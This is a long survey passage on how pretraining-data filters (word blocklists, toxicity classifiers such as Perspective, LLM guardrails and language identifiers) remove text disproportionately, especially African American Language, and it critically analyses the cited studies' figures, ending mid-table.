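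This is reassuring about the step from English to other languages, but Sabolčec and colleagues caution that the original English classifier must be unbiased. On CulturalBench they compared one quality classifier with another, so the result cannot show how much cultural knowledge both might have discarded.

Translation can also distort the scores. NVIDIA's developers translated pages from nine languages into English and kept those that the Nemotron-CC classifiers rated highly. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, they discovered after training had begun that some of the high-scoring pages were advertisements and everyday conversations, possibly because translation software tends to turn casual writing into tidy, standard English. Sabolčec and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing their translation model to preserve each page's style, including its mistakes.

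## What counts as "toxic": word lists, classifiers and guardrails

Quality filters do little to remove abuse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) built two quality classifiers in the style of GPT-3's and ran them on text from Common Crawl. Both kept a larger share of the sentences that other tools had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The classifier trained on Wikipedia kept at least 90% of the flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the one trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 69% and 55%. Developers who want to keep abuse out of a corpus therefore add word blocklists and toxicity classifiers, and companies that run chatbots add guardrails.

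### What the tools look for

The most influential definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that launched a free toxicity classifier called Perspective in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions for labelling Perspective's training examples were looser, since people could label a comment toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive others away. Under those instructions, a friend's foul-mouthed joke that makes everyone laugh is toxic, even though it doesn't meet the published definition.

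The published definition of toxicity depends on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so at least some toxic posts had kept readers engaged.

Toxicity is also broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexuality. A filter meant to remove hate speech has to tell apart several kinds of text that can share a vocabulary:

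- An attack on a group may contain no slur. One sentence in ToxiGen, a test set, ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.
- A mention names a group without judging it, as in "I am a gay man".
- Counter-speech often repeats an insult in order to object to it.
- A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves, sometimes as a friendly greeting.
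- Writing about sex or health uses words for the body that also appear in pornography.

### Word lists

The best-documented blocklist is the one used to filter C4, a corpus built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train Google's T5 model. The list is a public file of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words that its compilers first used to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. If a page contains any word on the list, the filter removes the whole page. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the removed material in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

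The ToxiGen sentence would pass this test because it contains nothing obscene. A leaflet on safe sex would fail because "sex" is on the list. A news report that quotes a listed slur to condemn it would also fail, as would a greeting that uses a reclaimed slur on the list. An article about gay couples might be removed because of other words it is likely to contain, such as the "sex" in "same-sex marriage".

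Long pages are more likely to be removed. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and words are independent, a page of *n* words is kept with probability (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which is 96% for 400 words and 37% for 10,000. The sizes of C4 with and without the blocklist fit this pattern. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for those that stayed.

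Dodge and colleagues then used a model to label each document with the variety of English it most resembled. The model was trained on tweets, so it may not recognise dialect reliably on web pages. The blocklist removed 42% of documents labelled AAL and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of White-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest. AAL documents were therefore 62% as likely to be kept as White-aligned ones, and Hispanic-aligned documents 72% as likely. Vocabulary probably explains much of the gap for AAL. The list includes "ass", and in AAL "his ass" can mean "him". The list also includes a reclaimed slur that many Black speakers use to address each other casually.

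The blocklist is not the main reason that C4 contains so little AAL. Only 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus are labelled as AAL, and the removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Removing the list would therefore have substantially increased the number of AAL documents, but they would still have made up only roughly one in 900. The rest of the scarcity comes from the web crawl, from C4's other filters (one of which requires 99% certainty that a page is in English) or from a labelling model that misses AAL on web pages.

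The list removed much besides pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary and judged 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, to be largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The clusters are a rough guide to content, since a medical cluster can contain obscene pages and a sexual one can contain sex education.

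Dodge and colleagues found that, of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. They read a random sample of 50 removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most removals in the sample were therefore what the blocklist's users wanted, and with so few documents, either figure could be off by ten percentage points or more. Even so, these error rates are high for a filter that deletes whole pages, and the researchers recommend against using blocklists on web data.

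Lists of hateful words have the same weakness. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one drawn from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech terms. Its five most frequent matches in their web text were "slave", "blacks", "dykes", "married to" and "of white". The last two would match harmless phrases such as "married to a teacher" and "a glass of white wine". The most frequent match for the list used in C4, which they call the Shutterstock list, was "dick". Many of these matches were probably the name Dick, since every sentence in their experiment named a person.

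### Classifiers and the people who label their examples

To build a toxicity classifier, people label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and a program adjusts its internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It can then score any new text. Unlike a word list, a classifier can learn that "kill" is harmless before "time", but it also learns the annotators' labeling habits.

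*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American Language (AAL), the more likely the workers were to have labelled it offensive in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the other (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAL as offensive, against 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second flagged 26.0% of those in AAL as abusive, against 4.5% of those in White-aligned English.

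An accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The first classifier agreed with the workers on 94.3% of AAL tweets but only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. The workers had labelled more than three quarters of the collection offensive, and probably an even larger share of the AAL tweets, so a classifier that called nearly all AAL tweets offensive would usually match their labels. The errors were on the few AAL tweets the workers had considered harmless.

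Software had estimated the dialect of these tweets, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors offensive as tweets by White authors. Sap and colleagues assumed that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average, and they acknowledge that they did not test this.

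They did test whether information about a tweet's dialect or its author's race would change annotators' ratings. Each of 1,351 tweets received five ratings in each version of the task. When workers had no information about the author, they answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings of AAL tweets when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the task stated the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

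The wording of the question mattered even more. Workers with no information about the author answered "yes" only 26.9% of the time when asked whether an AAL tweet offended them personally. The experiment cannot show which answers were right, and some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were White, so a different pool might have answered differently. But the same tweets clearly get different training labels depending on what annotators know and are asked.

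### Perspective and its replacements

Perspective had the same difficulty with dialect. Sap and colleagues report that it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Jigsaw also found in early tests that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. It published that failure and ran a public competition to reduce such errors, a response that Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers.

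*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier, more favourable evaluation of Perspective using HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. Perspective made fewer kinds of error than the freely downloadable models tested and had no systematic bias against a particular group. It still performed poorly on counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. HateCheck did not cover dialect or hate expressed without slurs, so these results do not conflict with Sap's.

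Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data. The corpora that developers filtered with it will still reflect its judgements, even after nobody can query the classifier.

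Its scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them on a test set in which half the comments were toxic. A well-calibrated score of 0.8 on that set means that four in five comments with that score are toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. Toxic text is much rarer on the web. If 2% of sentences are toxic, the odds fall to 4 × 2/98, or about 0.08 to 1, so only about one in thirteen sentences with a score of 0.8 would be toxic. If a developer set the threshold at 0.8 and expected to be right four times in five, most of the text discarded near the threshold would be harmless.

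Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, about a short paragraph, so developers had to split a web page into pieces to score all of it. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Filtering a corpus at the same threshold a year later could therefore have removed quite different text.

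Some of Perspective's replacements inherit its concept of toxicity. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but the underlying model may change while the name users access it by stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare new tools with it. They also caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much about it, and that less open tools may be worse.

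### Guardrails

A guardrail is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. It receives the text, usually with a list of forbidden categories, and outputs a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" with the category it assigns. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, uses fourteen categories based on Meta's usage policy. MD-Judge, from an academic project, uses 66. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, adds a third verdict, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy.

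A company can change the definition of harm used by a guardrail such as Llama Guard by rewriting the prompt, without collecting new labels. This makes such guardrails more flexible than Perspective. Two companies with the same guardrail can therefore apply different definitions, and outsiders will know only if the companies publish their prompts.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran these three guardrails and four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase word lists, the toxicity classifier used for the open corpus Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and judged whether to remove them. Four examples from the paper illustrate how the tools differ.

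| Sentence | Four filters | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard | Annotators' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a clinician examines a wart | Only Dolma's flags it | Safe | Safe | Controversial | Keep |
| Advert for webcam sex performers | All pass it | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Remove |
| Advert for call girls in Hyderabad | All pass it | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Keep |
| Advert for cannabis sweets | All pass it | Unsafe | Unsafe | Controversial | Remove |

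The guardrails detected adverts that contained no listed word, which is an improvement on the word lists. The annotators wanted to remove one advert for sex work because it treated women as objects, but wanted to keep a similar one because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. This inconsistency makes human judgement an unreliable standard for counting a filter's mistakes.

### Whom the filters remove from web text

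Developers disclose little about which of these tools they use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and the datasets behind them, and found eight approaches to keeping out harmful text, including training only on trusted sources, word lists, toxicity classifiers and unspecified "safety policies". For ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mention no such filtering, though the developers may still have filtered. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some later reports disclose more. The Apertus report, for example, gives the model's toxicity cut-off.

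Stranisci and Hardmeier then measured the effect of seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 web documents each and found every mention of a person listed in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had an average of 128,000 mentions. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. For Perspective and profanity-check, another toxicity classifier, they set the threshold at 0.8.

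| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
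| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The figures are the shares of mentions that each filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically reduce how often women appear in training data, and the figures for most of the harm filters support this. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, and profanity-check did so four times as often. Perspective removed mentions of both groups at almost the same rate.

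The effect on the finished corpus is much smaller, because these filters removed so little. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would account for about 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which removed the most of any harm filter. The quality classifier based on Reddit links would raise their share to 24.7%. In this experiment, a developer who used both would end up with a higher share of mentions of women than the raw web had.

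The harm filters removed more mentions of women partly because they removed pornography, as many developers intend. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations removed were much the same as those in the original text. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap between the sexes would remain if pornography were excluded.

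The tools also flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of the 2,649 that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who replaces one toxicity classifier with another may remove a similar amount of text but largely different sentences.

These findings cover only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, and they are based on who is mentioned in a text rather than who wrote it. A filter could treat mentions of famous people from different groups evenly and still discard writing by ordinary people from those groups.

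### Flag rates for transgender people and women

In their 2026 audit, which included guardrails, Stranisci and colleagues searched for famous names and also for words that indicate gender or national origin. Several of the gaps they found are large.

| Tool | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
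| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. But Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men, at 18.9% and 23.8%.

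Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on sentences that, by their description, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not rejection rates for the web. In the earlier experiment on unselected text, the Shutterstock list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions, but here it flagged about half or more of every group's.

Selecting sentences in this way can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people. The Shutterstock list flags ten of each, and the other filters flag three more about transgender people and eleven more about cisgender people. The list has then flagged 10 of the 13 flagged sentences about transgender people (77%) and 10 of the 21 about cisgender people (48%). These rates nearly match the audit's, although in this example the list treats the two groups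 identically and the filters together remove fewer sentences about transgender people.

The guardrails were not used to select the sentences, but the selection can still distort how often they flag each group. If more of the selected sentences about one group contain sexual words, a guardrail that is strict about sexual content will flag that group more often. A fairer comparison would run the guardrails on a random sample of sentences about each group.

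The published numbers also do not quite fit the description of the sample. If each sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For men they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences passed all four. This makes it hard to estimate the rates on ordinary text.

The most extreme result is for Central America. Among sentences that mention the region's countries or people, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard's rate for all other regions combined was 26.2%. Stranisci and colleagues do not say how many sentences mention Central America, but there must be at least about 445, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them and HateBERT 0.4%, and a smaller group could not produce both percentages.

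That is enough to rule out a result caused by a few unusual sentences, but not one caused by a few unusual pages. It seems unlikely that 99% of ordinary sentences about Central America would contain an obscene word. More likely, one template, such as an advert for pornography or escorts, appeared hundreds of times with small variations. The confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent, so they would not account for such repetition. Until someone counts the separate pages and websites, the result is weak evidence about how the tools treat Central Americans.

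There is better evidence that identity words can themselves raise a toxicity score. In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.

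### How far the tools agree with each other and with people

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between the tools with Cohen's kappa. If two tools classify a share *p* of sentences the same way, and would do so for a share *e* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard had a kappa of only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, perhaps because its categories give more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

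MD-Judge agreed more with the Shutterstock word list (0.50) than with Llama Guard. Despite its billions of parameters, MD-Judge may often flag text because of the same few obscene words that the list matches. Those words may also be a good sign of sexual content, which both MD-Judge and the list are meant to find. Replacing the words with clinical synonyms and running MD-Judge again would help to separate the two explanations.

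The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. Their most common reason was that the sentence gave practical information. They also wanted to keep many political opinions, some of which the guardrails had flagged.

These figures probably overstate how often the tools are wrong. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and such sentences are likely to be borderline. The two annotators were linguistics students on an internship, and the task asked them to weigh the harm of removing each text against the harm of keeping it, which encourages leniency. They gave the same verdict 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each voted to keep about 83% of all the texts if they were equally lenient. The high retention rate for flagged sentences therefore partly reflects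 the annotators' general reluctance to remove text.

Developers built the guardrails to judge what users ask and what chatbots answer, but the audit gave them single sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them. It might be reasonable to treat an escort advert more strictly in a chat than in a corpus of billions of pages.

### Hateful and private text that passes

The same tools let through much of what they are meant to catch. In the 2025 audit, all five commercial services missed too much hate expressed through stereotypes or coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others. The tools can also perform much worse in languages other than English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

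Filters also miss harms they were not built to detect. A list of obscene words, for example, will not catch someone's home address. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. About a third of the sentences Llama Guard classified as unsafe concerned privacy, and another third concerned intellectual property.

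MD-Judge placed 2,948 of the sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, a category that three of the filters are meant to cover. Some of these sentences are presumably hate speech that the filters missed. But annotators wanted to keep nine in ten of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read, so many of the 2,948 may be false alarms.

Changing the threshold cannot fix both kinds of error at once. Suppose a classifier gives the ToxiGen sentence about melanin a score of 0.3 and "I am a gay man" a score of 0.6. Any threshold low enough to remove the attack also removes the harmless sentence. The classifier would have to score the attack higher than the harmless sentence, which requires different training examples or information about who is speaking and to whom.

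## Dialects and the problem of telling who was removed

Researchers must identify which pages are in a dialect before they can test whether a filter discards that dialect more often than standard English. Web pages are seldom labeled by dialect, so most published figures for African American Language (AAL) rely on a second program that predicts the dialect and can make mistakes.

### What counts as a dialect

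A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. In African American Language (AAL), "he be driving" means that he drives habitually, "he at home" is grammatical without "is", and "my phone finna die" means that the phone is about to die. A sentence is an error only if it breaks the rules of the writer's own variety, so "he be driving" would be a mistake in AAL if it described one trip happening now.

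Some varieties differ from standard English much more than others. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, describes Indian English as keeping standard grammar but differing in vocabulary and pronunciation. It describes Jamaican English as a creole, a language that grew out of contact between other languages and became a community's mother tongue. Jamaican English has its own pronouns and marks tense with separate words before the verb.

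Dialect is easily confused with informality. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection ?* (2025) prints a political tweet that software had labelled African American English. The tweet's most obvious markers are the spellings "wat" and "u", which people use in every dialect. Dialect also differs from topic, since an encyclopedia article about a rapper can be in standard English.

A dialect also does not correspond exactly to an ethnic group. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) points out that not all African Americans speak AAL and not all its speakers are African American. Many speakers also write standard English in some situations. A filter could therefore remove a lot of AAL while keeping most pages by African Americans, or the reverse.

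### How a program decides that a page is English

Most large text pipelines identify languages with fastText, a fast and simple type of classifier. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, explain how it works. The program breaks a text into words and short runs of letters, so that "finna" also yields "fin", "inn" and "nna". During training it has learned a list of numbers for each piece. It adds these lists together and converts the total into a raw score *z* for every language it knows. The probability of English is then

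*p*(English) = e^*z*(English) / Σ e^*z*(*k*),

where the sum runs over all the languages *k*. The probabilities always add up to 1, so languages compete. Suppose a page has raw scores of 2 for English, 1 for Danish and 0 for Dutch. Its probability of English is 0.67, just above the 0.65 that FineWeb requires. If a few odd spellings raise the Danish score to 1.5, the probability of English drops to 0.57 and the page fails, although the evidence for English is as strong as before.

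*Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that researchers use the same algorithms and features to identify dialects as they do to identify languages. Whether this method classifies AAL as English therefore depends on which training texts were labeled English. Those texts often come from clean sources such as Wikipedia and government documents, where "finna" is rare.

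*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) reports that the popular language identifier langid.py misclassified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. A likely reason is that "af" and "den" are common Danish words.

#### Creoles and close relatives

A creole that takes most of its words from English can be mistaken for English. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers, most of them language researchers, to label web text in languages they knew. They then used langid.py to remove stray English lines from the other languages, but exempted Nigerian Pidgin because the program misclassified too much of it as English. The same mistake can remove Pidgin text from a Pidgin corpus and let it into an English one. The finished collection has 373,230 lines, of which two are in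 Nigerian Pidgin.

Some sentences are correct in two languages, but a language identifier still labels each one as a single language. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected hundreds of these, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. The identifier OpenLID assigned 91% of the Czech-Slovak sentences to Czech. GlotLID, another identifier, assigned 97% of the Portuguese-Galician sentences to Portuguese and 2% to Galician. None of these labels is wrong individually, but a developer who accepts them all leaves Galician with almost none of the shared text. Some identifiers favour the smaller language, as fastText's own did when it assigned 62% of the Czech-Slovak sentences to Slovak.

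Developers can make a corpus purer by requiring two language identifiers to agree, but this may exclude some languages more than others. Fedorova and colleagues tested this rule on sentences from parliamentary debates. It correctly identified 77% of the Croatian sentences but only 29% of the Serbian ones in Latin script. On Twitter users' posts, the two identifiers never agreed on a correct label for Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the three languages tested. The team still adopted the rule for HPLT 4.0, a large multilingual corpus, because it produced the fewest false labels overall, but warned that some language groups need caution.

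The same team merged eight Arabic dialects into a single label because earlier versions kept confusing them. This prevents a filter from discarding Egyptian Arabic because it doesn't resemble another kind of Arabic. But nobody can use the labels to count how much Egyptian Arabic a later filter removes.

#### Pages that mix languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested language identification programs on such sentences in ten language pairs, counting each program's two most probable languages as its answer. The highest rate of naming both languages correctly was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. For English and Hindi, no program exceeded 0.5%. The programs often named one of the two languages, with a strong bias towards dominant ones such as English.

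A filter for an English corpus checks only whether a page scores high enough for English, so many pages that mix English and Hindi may pass. But a page with equal evidence for both languages would score about 0.5 for each. That is below both FineWeb's cut-off of 0.65 for English and the 0.69 that *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* requires for Hindi, so neither corpus would include the page.

#### What the newer tests leave out

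Language identifiers do much worse on ordinary web text than on the clean translations developers usually test them with. The usual measure is F1, which combines how much of a language's text a program finds with how often its labels are right. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard set of translations but 68.6 on their web text, counting only languages it covers. Ojo and colleagues report that it scored 95.7 on translations and 71.8 on tweets.

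These averages cover many languages, so we can infer little from them about English web pages. In the examples from Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the English lines that GlotLID misclassified were mostly names and references. GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, an Indonesian language, and a citation of boxing records as Scots. None of these tests from 2025 and 2026 compares AAL with other English, so the most direct comparison is still the one from 2017.

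### Four identifiers on 20,000 tweets

Blodgett and O'Connor tested language identifiers on tweets with vocabulary typical of African American neighbourhoods and tweets with vocabulary typical of White ones. They drew 2,500 tweets from each group in each of four length bands. After reading hundreds of the tweets, they judged that nearly all were in English, so any other answer was almost always a mistake. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each identifier recognised as English in the shortest and longest bands.

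| Identifier | Up to 5 words: African American, White | Ratio | Over 15 words: African American, White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0, 70.8 | 0.96 | 96.2, 99.8 | 0.96 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8, 77.9 | 0.81 | 98.0, 99.6 | 0.98 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6, 94.2 | 0.93 | 99.5, 99.9 | 1.00 |
| Twitter | 54.0, 73.7 | 0.73 | 98.5, 95.1 | 1.04 |

The gaps reached almost 20 percentage points on short tweets, which give a program little evidence. These gaps mattered for studies of Twitter because 42% of the African American-aligned tweets had five words or fewer. On the longest tweets, the ratios were close to 1, and Twitter's identifier did better on the African American-aligned tweets.

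Rules for pretraining corpora often discard texts under 50 words, so the large gaps on very short texts would seldom affect those corpora. However, the 2017 test recorded only the most likely language for each text, while C4's filter required 99% certainty that a page was in English. English can easily be a page's most likely language without reaching that level, so the test does not show how much AAL such a threshold removes.

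### A dialect label learned from tweets

The method that sorted these tweets has since become the usual way to find AAL in large collections of text. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it from public, geotagged tweets sent in 2013. They looked up the percentages of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census area around each tweet, then averaged each percentage over all of a user's tweets.

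They then fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one per group. Each tweet has its own mix of the four, usually close to the user's local percentages, and each word is drawn from one of the vocabularies according to that mix. Fitting the model finds the word frequencies that best explain millions of tweets. It shows, for example, that "finna" is more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods. For a new text, the model estimates what share of the words came from each vocabulary. Researchers often treat a text as AAL if the African American share exceeds 0.8.

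The vocabulary the model learned includes known features of AAL. But Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated to call the resulting collections AAL and standard English because, strictly, the model captures words that correlate with where people live.

The model also does not use word order. It counts words one by one, so it can detect distinctive words and spellings but misses much of the grammar that defines the dialect. In "He at home", for example, it cannot detect that "is" is missing, because the three remaining words are all ordinary. This may matter less on Twitter, where people often spell words as they say them, than on web pages.

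### How much AAL is in training corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the tweet-based classifier to 12 openly available pretraining corpora, counting a document as AAL if AAL was the most likely of the classifier's four labels. The share of documents labelled AAL ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered pool of web text. C4 had 0.07%, FineWeb 0.03% and DCLM's corpus 0.01%. Of the documents labelled AAL, 17% appeared in more than one corpus.

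The top figure is uncertain because its margin of error is half its size and the raw counts, 684,099 of about 176 million sampled documents, would give 0.39%. Averaging across files instead of documents might explain the difference. Either way, the share is far below the roughly 10% of Americans who speak AAL, an estimate Deas and colleagues cite. That benchmark is high, though, because these corpora contain English from all over the world and AAL speakers do not write everything in AAL.

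The ranking suggests that stricter filtering leaves less AAL, but the corpora come from different sources. The Pile, for example, includes a lot of material from outside the web crawl, so a low share of AAL could reflect what the developers collected.

Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu reduces this problem, because developers made the second by selecting educational pages from the first. The AAL-labelled share is about thirty times smaller in FineWeb-Edu. If both counts refer to the same release, the selection kept AAL-labelled pages at about 3% of the rate for other pages. Dialect may not explain the whole gap, because pages of song lyrics would fail a test of educational value in any dialect.

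#### Scores from 16 filters

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters, including a language identifier, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, on text from RedPajama-v2. They took 235,490 documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.8 and the same number with a White-aligned probability of at least 0.8, which they call White Mainstream English. They put the filters' scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

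Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language identifier, gave AAL documents lower scores on average. Deas and colleagues report that nine of the 16 differences were statistically significant. Two of the three filters that scored AAL higher used Wikipedia in their reference corpora, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and earlier work on a replica of GPT-3's filter found that it gives longer texts higher scores.

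Differences between mean scores do not show how much of each group a filter removes. Suppose every document in group A scores 0.6, while in group B 80% score 0.5 and 20% score 0.9. Group B has the lower mean, 0.58, but a filter that keeps only documents scoring above 0.7 removes all of A and keeps a fifth of B. A developer needs the share of each group's documents that score above the threshold actually used, which the study does not report.

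The researchers also tested the filters on AAL from conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts over both other sources, and 12 favored tweets over lyrics. The filters' treatment of AAL depends heavily on the kind of text. Conversation transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the amount of natural AAL in training data more than the filters do.

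### C4 before and after its blocklist

The study's cleanest comparison is between two versions of C4, one filtered with the blocklist and one without it. Both versions have the same source and other filters, so the blocklist alone accounts for the difference between them.

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled AAL | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
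| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |

The list removed AAL-labelled documents nearly five times as often as documents overall. It kept 62.8% of AAL-labelled documents and 92.4% of all documents, a retention ratio of 0.68. The 37.2% loss is a little smaller than the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found, but in both cases filtering removed AAL text disproportionately.

Deas and colleagues also searched for 17 grammatical features of AAL with a different program, which people had helped to train on examples of each feature. Every feature was rarer after the blocklist was applied. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", had been the most common feature and became far less common. The list therefore changed the kind of AAL in the corpus as well as the amount. Speakers from different regions and social classes use these features at different rates, so the list may have removed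 more of some speakers' language than of others'.

### What the label picks out

To check the tweet-based classifier, the researchers recruited three AAL speakers trained in linguistics or computational linguistics. The speakers read 1,054 texts from C4 and judged, among other things, whether each contained identifiable features of AAL.

| Probability of AAL, according to the classifier | Documents in C4 | Share with AAL features, according to speakers |
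|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
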